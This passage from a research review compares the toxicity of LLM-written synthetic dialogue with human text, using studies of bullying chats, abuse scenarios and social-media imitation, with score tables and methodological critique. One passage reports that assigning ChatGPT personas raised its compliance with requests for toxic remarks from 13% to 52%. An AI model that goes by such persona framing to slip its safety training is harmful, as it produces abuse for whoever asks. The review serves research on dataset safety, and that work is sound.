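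By contrast, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes WildChat-4.8M, a collection of real chats between people and OpenAI's models. Its publishers removed 1.54 million conversations they judged toxic, about a third of the collection, and kept 3.20 million. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, which had safety training.

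A few people who sent the same kind of request thousands of times could account for much of that third, since the collection contains many frequently repeated queries. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of users involved, and it doesn't distinguish toxic requests from toxic replies. Even so, it is far higher than the figure for any synthetic dataset described here. When a model writes both sides of a conversation from harmless seeds, no user is trying to elicit toxic text.

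### When builders want toxic text

Polite small talk rarely triggers a built-in filter. The filter matters more to dataset builders who want toxic text, usually to train a classifier to detect it.

For *YouthSafe* (2025), language models wrote examples of risky conversations between young people and AI systems. The finished data covered 78 of the 91 types of risk on the researchers' list. Some of the missing types concerned how companies train their models, which a conversation can't show. Others were severe scenarios, such as simulated child abuse, that the models consistently refused to write. The models wrote 8,450 usable excerpts on the remaining types. Their built-in filters therefore blocked certain subjects completely but let many other harmful ones through.

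A filter might also let a builder generate text but spoil its quality. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, suspected this of GPT-3 Curie, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date. They worked with six human-written collections of online posts, not with dialogue. For each collection they trained one copy of Curie on the toxic posts and another on the non-toxic ones, and had each copy write about 40,000 new posts. A classifier trained on the human posts then discarded any new post that didn't fit its intended label, or that it was less than 70% sure about. These are the shares that survived:

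| Collection | Subject | Toxic posts kept | Non-toxic posts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | English hate speech | 3.6% | 96.1% |
| GermEval | German toxic language | 12.6% | 86.3% |
| Founta | English hate speech | 12.8% | 99.5% |
| PCL | Patronizing language | 23.5% | 97.4% |
| HatEval | English hate speech | 54.7% | 93.7% |
| Stormfront | English hate speech | 57.1% | 95.4% |

Curie's attempts at toxic posts passed the filter much less often than its attempts at harmless ones. The posts that did pass were often poor training data. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz trained new classifiers on synthetic posts alone and tested them on human ones. They used a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many posts of each kind a classifier finds with how often it is right. On the Davidson collection, the score fell from 92.4 with human training data to 45.7 with synthetic data. On three of the six collections,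 the score did not fall significantly. For patronizing language, adding synthetic examples to the human ones raised the best score slightly, from 71.8 to 73.7.

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz think that Curie's "harm filter" is the likely cause, since it would block open hatred but let subtle condescension through. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. Stormfront is a white supremacist forum, so a filter against hate should have affected imitations of its posts most, yet the classifiers kept more than half of them and fewer than a quarter of the imitated patronizing posts. Differences between the six classifiers, or between the collections, could explain the pattern equally well. The researchers compare their results with an earlier GPT-2 study, but that study used a different classifier to discard posts. They did not test their own procedure on a model without a harm filter, so the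 filter's effect remains a guess.

The best-known counterexample to the idea of a reliable built-in filter is the persona experiment by Deshpande and colleagues, which dates from March 2023. Besides asking ChatGPT for remarks about a target, mostly negative ones, they ran a second test that is closer to ordinary dialogue generation. They gave ChatGPT 2,000 unfinished sentences, spread evenly from harmless to very toxic, and scored a single continuation of each. The average toxicity scores for both tests were:

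| Persona | Asked for remarks about a target | Continuing a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 0.53 |

When ChatGPT was not asked for an insult, even dictator personas made it only a little more toxic than it was without a persona. Personas defined only by bad character made it much more toxic in both tests. Generated small talk between a vegan and a dog owner should therefore have scores close to those at the top of the right-hand column.

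Another result from the experiment is more worrying for dataset builders, because nearly all of them assign the model a character. ChatGPT complied with requests for toxic remarks 13% of the time without a persona, 38% as "a normal person", and 52% as a well-known businessperson. Playing almost anyone apparently made it less likely to refuse. A rude seed might therefore be more likely to draw a toxic reply from a model in character than tests of the plain chatbot would suggest.

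Developers have changed their safety training many times since then, but *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* still found the weakness in some models in 2025. In the ratings by Njifenjou and colleagues, models that played ordinary people stayed harmless, which also suggests that toxicity depends on the character a model plays. Dataset builders who report the model's name but not its characters therefore leave out information that readers need to judge how toxic the dialogue might be.

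### An experiment to separate the filters

To find out what each filter contributes, a researcher could generate dialogue from the same seeds with two versions of a model, one with safety training and one without. Both versions should have the same pretraining and instruction training. Comparing a finished chatbot with its raw pretrained version is easier, but any difference could then come from the instruction training. The researcher should also run the models on their own computers so that no provider screens the text.

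SODA's prompts would suit this experiment. Each one gives the story, introduces a long conversation between two named people, and ends with the first speaker's name, so even a model that can only continue text could respond to it. The seed stories should include some quarrels, because two versions of a model can hardly differ in toxicity if the stories give no one a reason to be rude.

The next step is to score all the raw conversations before any critic or added filter touches them, and to count refusals separately. Let *u* be the toxic share from the version without safety training, *s* the share from the version with it, and *f* the share that remains after the added filters. Then

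*f*/*u* = (*s*/*u*) × (*f*/*s*),

where the first factor on the right is the effect of safety training and the second is the effect of the added filters. Suppose *u* is 2%, *s* is 0.5% and *f* is 0.1%. Safety training has then removed 75% of the toxic conversations, and the added filters have removed 80% of the rest. In absolute terms the added filters did much less, because there was less left for them to find.

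When several filters are added, the number of conversations each one removes depends on the order they run in. If one filter flags 40 conversations in a thousand, another flags 30, and 20 are flagged by both, the second filter removes 30 if it runs first but only 10 if it runs after the other. SODA's figure of about 1% for Rewire may have this problem. Running every filter on all the raw conversations and publishing the overlaps would solve it. The classifier that measures toxicity should not be one of the filters, or *f* will be close to zero by construction. People should also check a sample.

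None of this would be expensive. Strongly toxic conversations made up 0.49% of Persona-Chat and 0.03% of its synthetic counterpart after round one. A researcher would need about 2,000 conversations from each version to detect a difference of that size four times out of five. Kim and colleagues paid about two cents per conversation in 2022, including filtering. At that rate, 2,000 conversations would cost $40. Detecting smaller differences, or getting a separate result for each kind of seed, would take more conversations.

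None of the dataset builders discussed here ran this experiment. Kim and colleagues counted what their filters removed, but they used only one model. Njifenjou and colleagues left the output unfiltered, but all their models had already been instruction-tuned. Hawkins and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, but they used isolated prompts instead of dialogues and added no filters. All three studies lacked a version of the dialogue generator without safety training.

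## Experiments on dialogues meant to contain abuse

Most of the datasets above consist of small talk, so their low toxicity is weak evidence of what a model would write if the story called for insults. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) had three models write their own versions of bullying scenarios that young people had already acted out. GPT-4o's chats were much less toxic than the human ones, Grok-2's were about twice as toxic, and Llama 3.3's were fairly close. All three models had the same seeds and instructions, so the large differences must come from the models or from the services that ran them.

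### The human and synthetic chats

The human-written data consists of ten group chats with 2,192 messages. Young Italians wrote them on WhatsApp for an earlier research project, each playing an assigned role, and other researchers later translated them into English. The chats use four scenarios: a shy boy invites his class to his ballet show; a top student gets classmates suspended by telling the teacher about their cigarettes; a parent's intervention leads to more homework for the class; and a video of a shy student dancing awkwardly spreads online.

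*SynBullying* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2025) used LLMs to generate synthetic chats from the same scenarios. The dataset has 40 chats from each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o (4,770 messages), xAI's Grok-2 (3,960) and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B (3,300). In each chat, a single model wrote the messages of all eleven characters: a victim, two bullies, four supporters of the victim and four supporters of the bullies. The models were prompted to write a realistic conversation and were explicitly allowed to make it offensive, with swearing.

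Kazemi and colleagues counted swear words with a word list. They also scored each message with ToxicBERT, a toxicity classifier that itself makes errors, and treated scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. Finally, they had a later version of GPT-4o read each full chat and label every message as harmful or harmless.

| Chats | Swear words per 100 tokens | Toxic messages | Harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
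| Human | 0.78 | 19.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 2.0% | 34.5% |
| Grok-2 | 1.36 | 39.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.26 | 15.4% | 38.6% |

In terms of the three predictions at the start, GPT-4o filtered toxicity, Grok-2 amplified it, and Llama 3.3 came closest to inheriting it, though it swore only a third as much as the humans.

GPT-4o's results are odd because its chats contain almost as many harmful messages as the human chats but only a tenth as many toxic ones. One explanation is that GPT-4o wrote bullying in clean language, which ToxicBERT would often miss because it scores one message at a time. Another is that GPT-4o labels too many messages as harmful. In the human chats, it marked 797 messages as harmful, while human experts had marked 664, or 30.3%. It may have mislabeled mild insults in its own chats at least as often.

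A separate test fits both explanations. Kazemi and colleagues trained a small classifier on the human chats to detect harmful messages. On a 0-to-100 score like the one Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz used, it reached 68.2 on human chats not used in training, 75.7 on Grok-2's chats, 61.7 on Llama's and 37.9 on GPT-4o's. The last score and the classifier's accuracy imply that it found only about 28% of the messages labelled harmful in GPT-4o's chats, so those messages don't look much like the harmful ones the young Italians wrote.

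In the reverse test, classifiers trained only on synthetic chats did poorly on human ones, scoring between 49.0 (GPT-4o) and 53.4 (Llama), compared with 68.2 for those trained on human chats. Adding Llama's chats to the human training data raised the score slightly, to 68.7, and adding either of the other synthetic sets lowered it.

### Swearing and toxicity by role

In the later paper, Kazemi and colleagues break these totals down by role. They define the profanity rate of a role *r* as

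100 × (swear words written by *r*) / (all tokens written by *r*),

and its toxicity as the average score of its messages,

(1/*N*ᵣ) Σ *t*(*m*),

where *N*ᵣ is the number of messages by that role and *t*(*m*) is the score of message *m*. The average uses the whole scale, so unlike a count of toxic messages it does not depend on a threshold.

The reported profanity rates were 8.73% for the human bullies, 7.64% for the bullies' supporters, 3.19% for the victims' supporters and 1.71% for the victims. Grok-2's bullies reached 37.64% and their supporters 26.74%. Llama's bullies nearly matched the human ones at 8.91%, but their supporters reached only 3.01%. GPT-4o's characters hardly swore.

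The figures for the four roles are probably swear words per 100 messages. They can't be per 100 tokens, as the formula implies, because the human chats as a whole contain 0.78 swear words per 100 tokens, and that average is lower than the figure for every role. Human messages average 8.34 tokens, so 0.78 per 100 tokens is about 6.5 per 100 messages. Averaging the figures for the four roles, weighted by how much each role wrote, gives 5.7. For Llama, the same two calculations give 4.1 and 3.9.

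The unit matters because the models wrote longer messages than the humans, averaging about 16 or 17 tokens for Grok-2 and Llama. If the bullies' messages were of typical length for their dataset, Llama's bullies swore only about half as often per word as the human ones, and Grok-2's swore a little over twice as often, rather than four times. Llama's near-perfect match with the humans is therefore partly a result of its longer messages.

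Toxicity followed the same order of roles. In the human chats, the average score was 0.268 for bullies, 0.243 for their supporters, 0.178 for the victim's supporters and 0.055 for victims. Kazemi and colleagues compared each model with the human chats by calculating the average absolute difference across the four roles. The difference was 0.155 for GPT-4o, whose scores were too low, 0.179 for Grok-2, whose scores were too high, and 0.060 for Llama.

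This measure misleadingly makes GPT-4o and Grok-2 look about equally wrong. The four human scores average 0.186 and scores can't go below zero, so even a model that wrote nothing toxic would be off by only 0.186. GPT-4o's gap is more than four fifths of that. Its toxicity was too low in every role, so its average must have been about 0.03, a sixth of the human level. If Grok-2's toxicity was too high in every role, its average was about 0.37, twice the human level.

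GPT-4o also gave the bullies a smaller share of the messages (18.2%, compared with 28.7% in the human chats) and the victim's supporters a larger one (43.4%, compared with 28.7%). This shift explains very little of the drop in toxicity, nearly all of which came from GPT-4o's characters writing milder messages than the humans in the same roles. If its characters had been as toxic as those humans, the shift would have lowered the average toxicity per message only from 0.201 to 0.192.

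### Why a close match can hide a large difference

Much of the comparison relies on Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two sets of shares differ. Suppose role *r* has a share *p*ᵣ of the messages in the human chats and *q*ᵣ in the synthetic ones, and let *a*ᵣ be the average of the two. The divergence is

½ Σ *p*ᵣ ln(*p*ᵣ/*a*ᵣ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵣ ln(*q*ᵣ/*a*ᵣ),

with both sums running over all roles. It is zero if the shares are identical. If they have nothing in common, for example because only bullies speak in one dataset and only victims in the other, it reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.693.

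For shares of messages, Kazemi and colleagues report divergences of 0.001 for Grok-2, 0.002 for Llama and 0.014 for GPT-4o, all close to zero on a scale that ends at 0.693. A small divergence can still reflect a noticeable difference. In GPT-4o's chats, the victim's supporters wrote about one and a half times as much as in the human ones.

The measure has a more serious limitation when the quantity is toxicity. To get shares, one has to divide each role's toxicity by the total, and this removes any information about the total itself. The human scores show the effect. Suppose a model made every role exactly half as toxic:

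| Role | Human toxicity | Half as toxic | Share of total (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullies | 0.268 | 0.134 | 36.0% |
| Bullies' supporters | 0.243 | 0.122 | 32.7% |
| Victim's supporters | 0.178 | 0.089 | 23.9% |
| Victims | 0.055 | 0.028 | 7.4% |

Half the toxicity is gone, but the shares are unchanged, so the divergence is exactly zero. It would also be zero if every score were divided by a hundred.

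All three models had divergences between 0.012 and 0.016 for toxicity by role, even though one had a sixth of the human toxicity and another had twice the human level. Grok-2 had the lowest divergence (0.0123) but differed most from the human dialogues in the amount of toxicity. The low divergences support a narrower conclusion, that all three models made bullies more toxic than victims, in roughly the same proportions as in the human dialogues.

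Swearing gave a similar result, with divergences of 0.0068 for Grok-2, 0.0277 for GPT-4o and 0.0320 for Llama. Kazemi and colleagues call GPT-4o the closest overall match here, but Grok-2 was closer by their own figures. Neither ranking helps somebody who wants realistic training data much, because one model hardly swore and the other swore far too much. Dataset builders who report a divergence should also report the amounts.

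### How the characters behaved

The human supporters of the victim were fairly aggressive. Their average toxicity was two thirds of the bullies' own, and 19.75% of their messages were commands or accusations, a higher share than for any other role. They attacked the bullies as well as defending the victim. The models wrote much more dutiful friends:

| | Human | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
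| Victim's supporters: messages that defend or apologise | 24.7% | 71.0% | 99.1% | 80.7% |
| Victim's supporters: jokes | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Bullies: jokes | 13.3% | 10.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Bullies: "you" and similar words, as a share of all words | 7.5% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 6.0% |

A GPT model classified the messages in the first three rows, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the first row is hard to attribute to classification errors. Even in the chats by Grok-2, which readily wrote abuse, the victim's friends stuck to defence in practically every message. A synthetic chat can therefore be less toxic because the good characters behave better, as well as because the bad ones are milder. Safety training might explain the better behaviour in GPT-4o's chats, but Grok-2 seems more likely to have followed the label "victim support" literally.

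The bullies GPT-4o wrote used "you" and similar words half as often as the human bullies, which suggests that they talked about the victim more and to the victim less. All three models also wrote fewer jokes for the bullies. In the human chats, mockery was a large part of what bullies and their supporters did.

The kinds of abuse also differed between models. General insults made up 41.9% of the abuse in the human chats, followed by curses and exclusion (19.7%), defamation (10.8%) and sexist insults (8.4%). GPT-4o came closest to this mix, with a divergence of 0.032. Grok-2 (0.074) and Llama (0.080) wrote too many sexist insults and attacks on relatives, and Grok-2 added racist insults, which the human chats did not contain. Llama was therefore the worst match for the kinds of abuse, although it was the best match for the amount of toxicity. These categories are rough. Kazemi and colleagues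 found that GPT-4o's labels matched those of human experts reasonably well for insults about relatives or bodies but very badly for defamation, on which human annotators had also disagreed with each other.

### Toxicity over the course of a chat

Toxicity rises and falls during real quarrels, so a dataset could have the right average toxicity but place it at the wrong points in a conversation. To check for this, Kazemi and colleagues divided each chat into 20 equal parts and averaged the toxicity of all messages in each part. In the human chats, toxicity was high from the start (between 0.226 and 0.263), fluctuated, peaked again at 0.263 around the middle, and fell to between 0.134 and 0.157 at the end.

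GPT-4o's curve had the highest correlation with the human one, at 0.55, followed by Llama's at 0.49. Grok-2's correlation was −0.33, so its chats tended to be more toxic where the human ones were less so. With only 20 points, however, unrelated curves would quite often produce a correlation that far from zero, so it is safer to conclude that Grok-2 did not follow the human pattern than that it reversed it.

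Correlation, like the divergence, doesn't measure amounts. Another measure, the square root of the summed squared gaps between the curves, is 0.775 for GPT-4o, 0.877 for Grok-2 and 0.236 for Llama. Across the 20 parts, these values correspond to typical gaps of 0.17, 0.20 and 0.05. Llama's curve was therefore the only one at about the right height, and it also rose and fell in roughly the right places.

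Grok-2's curve had a very low divergence from the human one (0.0067) despite the negative correlation. This is possible because neither curve was very steep. If one chat has 55% of its toxicity in the first half and another has 45%, toxicity falls in the first chat and rises in the second, but their divergence is only 0.005.

The human curve is uncertain because each of its 20 points averages about 110 messages, most of them from a few long chats. The peak in the middle could come from one heated argument.

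### Whether people recognised the bullying

Three experts, one in social science and two in computer science, rated 99 excerpts of 20 messages each without knowing which were human. The excerpts came from the beginning, middle and end of 33 chats. The raters decided whether each one contained bullying, which they defined as repeated, intentional aggression with an imbalance of power. They also rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

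| Chats | Bullying present | Fits the scenario | Roles plausible | Plausible between teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 4.73 | 4.51 | 4.38 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 4.57 | 3.94 | 4.11 |
| Grok-2 | 100% | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 4.74 | 4.40 | 4.36 |

By majority vote, 16 of GPT-4o's 24 excerpts (66.7%) contained bullying, as did all 27 human ones. If the two groups had been equally likely to lack bullying, all eight excerpts without it would have been GPT-4o's about once in 900 times. The true odds are less extreme because three excerpts came from each chat, but the difference is probably real.

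Kazemi and colleagues conclude that about a third of GPT-4o's conversations contain no identifiable bullying. The ratings don't fully support this, because the raters saw excerpts rather than whole conversations. If a chat began with bullying and ended with everybody making up, raters could have found no bullying in the last excerpt only. The paper doesn't report the results by stage of the conversation. The difference between excerpts and whole chats matters a lot to a dataset builder who wants to label whole chats as bullying.

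The realism ratings are less informative. Llama's chats were rated about as realistic as the human ones, while GPT-4o's scored 0.27 lower and Grok-2's 0.34 lower. With so few excerpts, gaps of that size are near the limit of what chance would produce. The raters also gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5. On one standard measure, they agreed no better than chance about which excerpts were more realistic. Their agreement was 0.86 on a measure that allows for lopsided ratings, but that mostly reflects their shared view that all the excerpts were quite realistic.

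Even so, the ratings show that readers can find dialogue plausible at very different levels of toxicity. Grok-2's chats were twice as toxic as the human-written ones, yet the experts found their characters more plausible in their roles. GPT-4o's chats had a tenth as many toxic messages, and the experts, none of whom was a teenager, still agreed on average that teenagers might talk like that.

### How far ten chats can go

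Ten chats are a small sample of human behaviour, and four of them, about the ballet show, supply half of the messages. The homework scenario supplies 6% of the human messages but 16% to 21% of the synthetic ones. If some scenarios provoke more abuse than others, this different mix alone would produce a difference between the human and synthetic averages. Kazemi and colleagues don't break toxicity down by scenario, so the size of this effect is unknown. It can hardly explain a sixfold difference, but it might explain the gap between Llama and the humans.

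The human chats were also role-played. In *BullyBench*, Verma, Balaaji and colleagues, including Kazemi, criticise existing datasets of youth bullying for relying on scripted role-play and lacking conversational realism. Young people who know that researchers will read their messages may hold back, or they may exaggerate because their role is to be nasty. Translation can also change how toxic the chats appear, since an Italian swear word can become a stronger or weaker English one. Dialogues that are twice as toxic as the human chats are therefore not necessarily twice as toxic as real bullying.

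The models had instructions to swear, but Kazemi and colleagues don't mention giving the young people any such instruction. Some of Grok-2's excess may therefore come from following that instruction. It is more striking that GPT-4o left out swearing, since the prompt had asked for it.

When a model refused to write a chat, the researchers repeated the request until they had enough chats. Neither paper reports how many times the models refused. If GPT-4o refused most often, its figures understate the total effect of its built-in filter.

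Kazemi and colleagues think strong safety and moderation filters probably explain GPT-4o's low toxicity. This is plausible, and the missing swear words are hard to explain otherwise. But the three models differ in more than their filters, so the comparison shows that the choice of model matters without identifying which part of the model is responsible.

The choice of model matters a great deal, and this finding doesn't depend on the ten human chats. Given the same prompts, Grok-2 produced 20 times as large a share of toxic messages as GPT-4o. A general claim about how toxic "synthetic dialogue" is would have to average over differences of that size. The ranking may no longer hold for current models, because the GPT-4o and Grok-2 versions are from February 2025 and all three developers have since released much newer models.

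### Violence against women and girls

*ConVAWG* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) worked with newer models and reached higher toxicity by adding it on purpose. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write 6,171 dialogues about violence against women and girls, across 200 scenarios. Real messages of this kind are private and often legal evidence, so researchers can rarely share them. Some of the authors work for the Forensic Capability Network, a British policing body.

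Each scenario starts from a short description of an invented woman or girl. The model builds a case around her, using official crime definitions, national statistics on victims, and similar cases from 410 published reviews of domestic homicides. It then plans a timeline of five to eight main events and divides each into smaller ones, with an escalation level from 0 (normal contact) to 4 (severe threats or violence). Events come closer together as the danger grows, and a severe incident may lead to a period of remorse and calm, as in many real abusive relationships. If something happens offline, the characters mention it in messages before or after.

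The model then writes the dialogues, which average about 15 turns. Finally, the system rewrites some of the abuser's messages to make them more toxic, depending on the escalation level, and leaves all other messages unchanged.

Much of the abuse can be expressed without toxic language. In one of the paper's examples, a man demands that his partner send a picture to prove she is on the bus and share her location, and says he is "asking for basic respect". The messages are controlling and rather frightening, but a toxicity classifier would detect little toxicity in them.

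Lyu and colleagues compared their dialogues with those of eight simpler systems, all starting from the same 50 characters. Five were models that received a single direct request. The other three were existing methods for generating dialogue in several steps, all running on the same Qwen model. The scores come from Detoxify, a classifier from the developer of ToxicBERT:

| System | Average toxicity |
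|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, direct | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2, direct | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct | 0.10 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, direct | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, direct | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B with SynDG | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-35B with DiaSynth | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-35B with SPASM | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 with ConVAWG | 0.17 |

The toxicity scores of the five direct models differ by a factor of two, far less than those of GPT-4o and Grok-2 did on the bullying scenarios. Llama came close to the human level on those scenarios but scored lowest here, although this was a slightly older version doing a different task. The method mattered as much as the model, since the same Qwen model scored 0.07 with one method and 0.15 with two others. A model's toxicity on one kind of abuse is therefore a poor predictor of its toxicity on another, or even on the same kind with a different prompt.

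ConVAWG's high toxicity score comes mostly from its last step. When Lyu and colleagues switched that step off, average toxicity fell from 0.144 to 0.038. GPT-5.2 could evidently write a detailed story of abuse, including threats and surveillance, in very mild language.

The extra toxicity made little difference to how good the dialogues seemed. Language models acting as judges rated the versions with and without the last step on a five-point scale, and their average ratings differed by at most 0.08. Human ratings are available for the finished dialogues. Six women rated the whole dataset and gave it an average of 4.62 out of 5, with 4.57 for whether the abusive language was plausible in its context. On ten scenarios for which they also rated two of the direct models, the averages were:

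| System | Overall | Plausible abusive language |
|---|---|---|
| ConVAWG | 4.62 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.33 | 4.40 |
| GPT-5.2, direct | 4.28 | 4.10 |

ConVAWG did best overall because of qualities such as how realistically its dialogues reflected the crimes. On abusive language, it tied with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's dialogues had considerably lower Detoxify toxicity scores.

Lyu and colleagues did not score any real abusive messages, so there is no human level to compare with 0.17. They do offer some indirect evidence that the dialogues are realistic. They trained a detector only on an existing set of 2,915 dialogues that people had labelled for manipulation, then ran it on ConVAWG. It flagged 56% of the dialogues at escalation level 1, 94% at level 2 and practically all of those at higher levels. It also flagged 37% at level 0, where the characters are supposed to be having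 a normal conversation.

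## Comparisons with real online discussion

Researchers can rarely obtain real messages between abusers and victims, but public forums hold millions of real arguments. Researchers can give a model a post that a person answered and score both replies with the same classifier. In a 2026 comparison of this kind, comments by GPT-5.2 scored a quarter to a third as high for toxicity as comments by Reddit users. A simulated version of Voat, a defunct forum with a right-wing audience, scored about a fifth higher than the real one, but the simulation's builders had chosen an "uncensored" model.

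### Imitating people on X, Bluesky and Reddit

In Alan Turing's test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) replaced the human judge with classifiers in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, because people often miss subtle signs that a machine wrote a text.

The study used 20 real replies from each of 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's r/politics forum, and 59 clusters of similar Bluesky accounts, each treated as one user. Nine open models then answered each of the same messages in one sentence, imitating the person who had originally replied. Eight of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The standard prompt included a description of the person's interests and style, which GPT-4o had written after reading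 a sample of their other replies.

A BERT classifier, trained on equal numbers of human and model replies, told them apart with at least 85% accuracy for every model on every platform, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT's output doesn't show which features distinguished the models' replies, so Pagan and colleagues also trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts replies using a series of simple tests, such as whether a reply has more than 20 words. The tests could use length, punctuation, emojis, hashtags, sentiment and other features, including the toxicity score from ToxicBERT, the classifier that Kazemi and colleagues used on the bullying chats.

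Toxicity was among the most useful features for telling model replies from human ones, for nearly all models on all three platforms. A feature can be useful whichever group scores higher, and Pagan and colleagues don't say whether the models were too polite or too rude. The two groups could even have the same average toxicity. If every model reply scored 0.2, while half of the human replies scored 0.01 and the other half 0.39, toxicity would separate the groups perfectly.

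Pagan and colleagues think toxicity is such a good clue because emotional expression is the hardest part of online discussion to imitate. A separate comparison of vocabulary supports this, since the models also differed from people in how often they used words for positive emotion, affection and optimism, and, on Reddit, words for aggression and power.

The text hardest to distinguish from human writing came from models without instruction training: the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and Apertus, a Swiss open model. The instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were easier to detect than their base versions. Pagan and colleagues suggest that instruction training gives text a recognisable style. Hawkins and colleagues found that this training usually lowers toxicity, which could be part of that style, but BERT could equally have detected the instruction-trained models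 by their tidy punctuation. Larger models, including the large Llama, were no better at passing for human than smaller ones.

The researchers then tried to make the imitations more convincing by adding one thing at a time:

| Addition | Effect on BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A description of the person | Almost none, or slightly higher |
| Ten of the person's own replies | About 2–6% lower |
| Related earlier posts by the same person | About 2–10% lower |
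| Further training on the platform's real replies | Mixed; often higher for models without instruction training |

Examples of a person's writing helped more than a description of it. This is a problem for the usual way of generating synthetic dialogue, which relies heavily on descriptions such as "I am a vegan". With the best combination, BERT's accuracy mostly fell to between 75% and 85% for the models without instruction training, and the instruction-trained models improved more.

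With the better prompts, toxicity still helped the random forest distinguish generated text from human text. It became less important on Bluesky but rose into the top three features on X and Reddit. Each feature's importance is relative to the others, so this rise doesn't mean the better prompts widened the gap in toxicity. Once a model uses hashtags and emojis as people do, the forest has to rely more on the remaining features. The ranking does suggest that prompting corrects formatting more easily than tone.

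Each model also wrote 20 replies to every message, and the researchers tried two ways of choosing one. The first picked the reply closest in meaning to the person's actual reply. The second picked the reply that a random forest rated most likely to be human, which typically lowered BERT's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points. The two methods chose the same reply for only 5–10% of messages, compared with the 5% expected by chance. On X, the median similarity in meaning to the actual reply was 0.17 for replies chosen by the random forest and 0.32 for those chosen by meaning. A dataset builder could use a similar classifier to restore some human tone, but the characters might then be rude about things that real people in the same conversation would not be rude about.

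### Joining Reddit threads about everyday topics

Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) do report the direction of the toxicity gap in *AI-human hybrid conversations*. They chose 120 Reddit threads, 30 each about entertainment, gaming, relationships and technology, which contained 48,315 human comments. The threads came from a collection that predates ChatGPT, so chatbots should have written few if any of these comments.

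GPT-5.2 then added 15 comments to each thread. For each one, it read the whole discussion so far, including its own earlier replies, chose a post or comment to answer, and wrote a reply. Some runs started with only the original post, and others also included the first 5, 15 or 25 human comments.

The researchers also varied the characters. In the generic condition, GPT-5.2 had no persona. In the persona condition, it played characters that combined an age group and gender with one of 17 writing styles, which the researchers had found by grouping real Reddit users on features that included profanity. One of the gaming styles stood out for frequent swearing. Each persona prompt also contained five comments from real users with that style. A third condition used the same kinds of persona but gave more turns to characters from groups that post less often, such as women in technology threads.

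Detoxify, the classifier that also scored Lyu and colleagues' dialogues about violence against women and girls, produced these averages:

| Comments by | Toxicity | Difference from humans | Change after seeing 25 human comments | Words per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 0.108 | | | 34 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 0.028 | −0.080 | +0.012 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2, personas | 0.035 | −0.073 | +0.012 | 36 |
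| GPT-5.2, personas from less active groups | 0.034 | −0.074 | +0.008 | 37 |

All three differences from humans are far too large to be due to chance. Personas almost completely corrected the length of the comments but closed only about a tenth of the gap in toxicity. GPT-5.2 could evidently copy how much people write and how often they talk about themselves without copying how rude they are.

Human context had a similarly small effect. When GPT-5.2 read 25 human comments before joining in, the gap shrank by between 11% and 16% compared with when it read none. After a correction for the number of tests, only the change in the generic condition was clearly distinguishable from chance. This is close to a direct test of inheritance, since the model was continuing a real human conversation. The result fits filtering much better than inheritance, which should have moved the model's comments most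 of the way to the human level.

When Lyu and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly for dialogues about abuse, the results averaged 0.08 on Detoxify. Real Reddit comments about games, films, gadgets and relationships averaged 0.108. The exact difference means little, because the two studies may not have used Detoxify in the same way, and one scored comments while the other scored dialogues. Still, it is surprising that ordinary Reddit discussion scored at least as high as a commercial model's dialogues about stalking and threats.

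Chakraborty and colleagues tested only one model, and their human threads had at least 50 comments each, which may favour subjects that people argue about. An average score also doesn't show how many comments readers would find offensive. Ten comments that each score 0.1 have the same average as nine that score 0 and one that scores 1.

### When the prompt contains a person's own tweets

It was hard to get GPT-5.2 to produce toxic text, but it is easier with some other models. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had six models reply to political posts on X from the 2024 US presidential election. Each model imitated 1,186 real users who had replied to the same posts. The study used one large and one small model from each of Google, Mistral and DeepSeek.

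One version of the prompt gave the model only the user's position on a left-right political scale. The other gave it the user's name, profile text and 30 of their tweets. The researchers scored the replies with Perspective and counted scores above 0.6 as toxic.

About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic. All six models produced few toxic replies when the prompt gave only a political leaning. Toxicity increased when the prompt included the tweets, and both of Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, exceeded the human rate.

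To find out whether the models were merely copying rude users, Nudo and colleagues compared each generated reply with the 30 tweets in its prompt. For a reply with toxicity score *t*, they calculated

*P*(*t*) = (number of the 30 tweets that score *t* or less) / 30.

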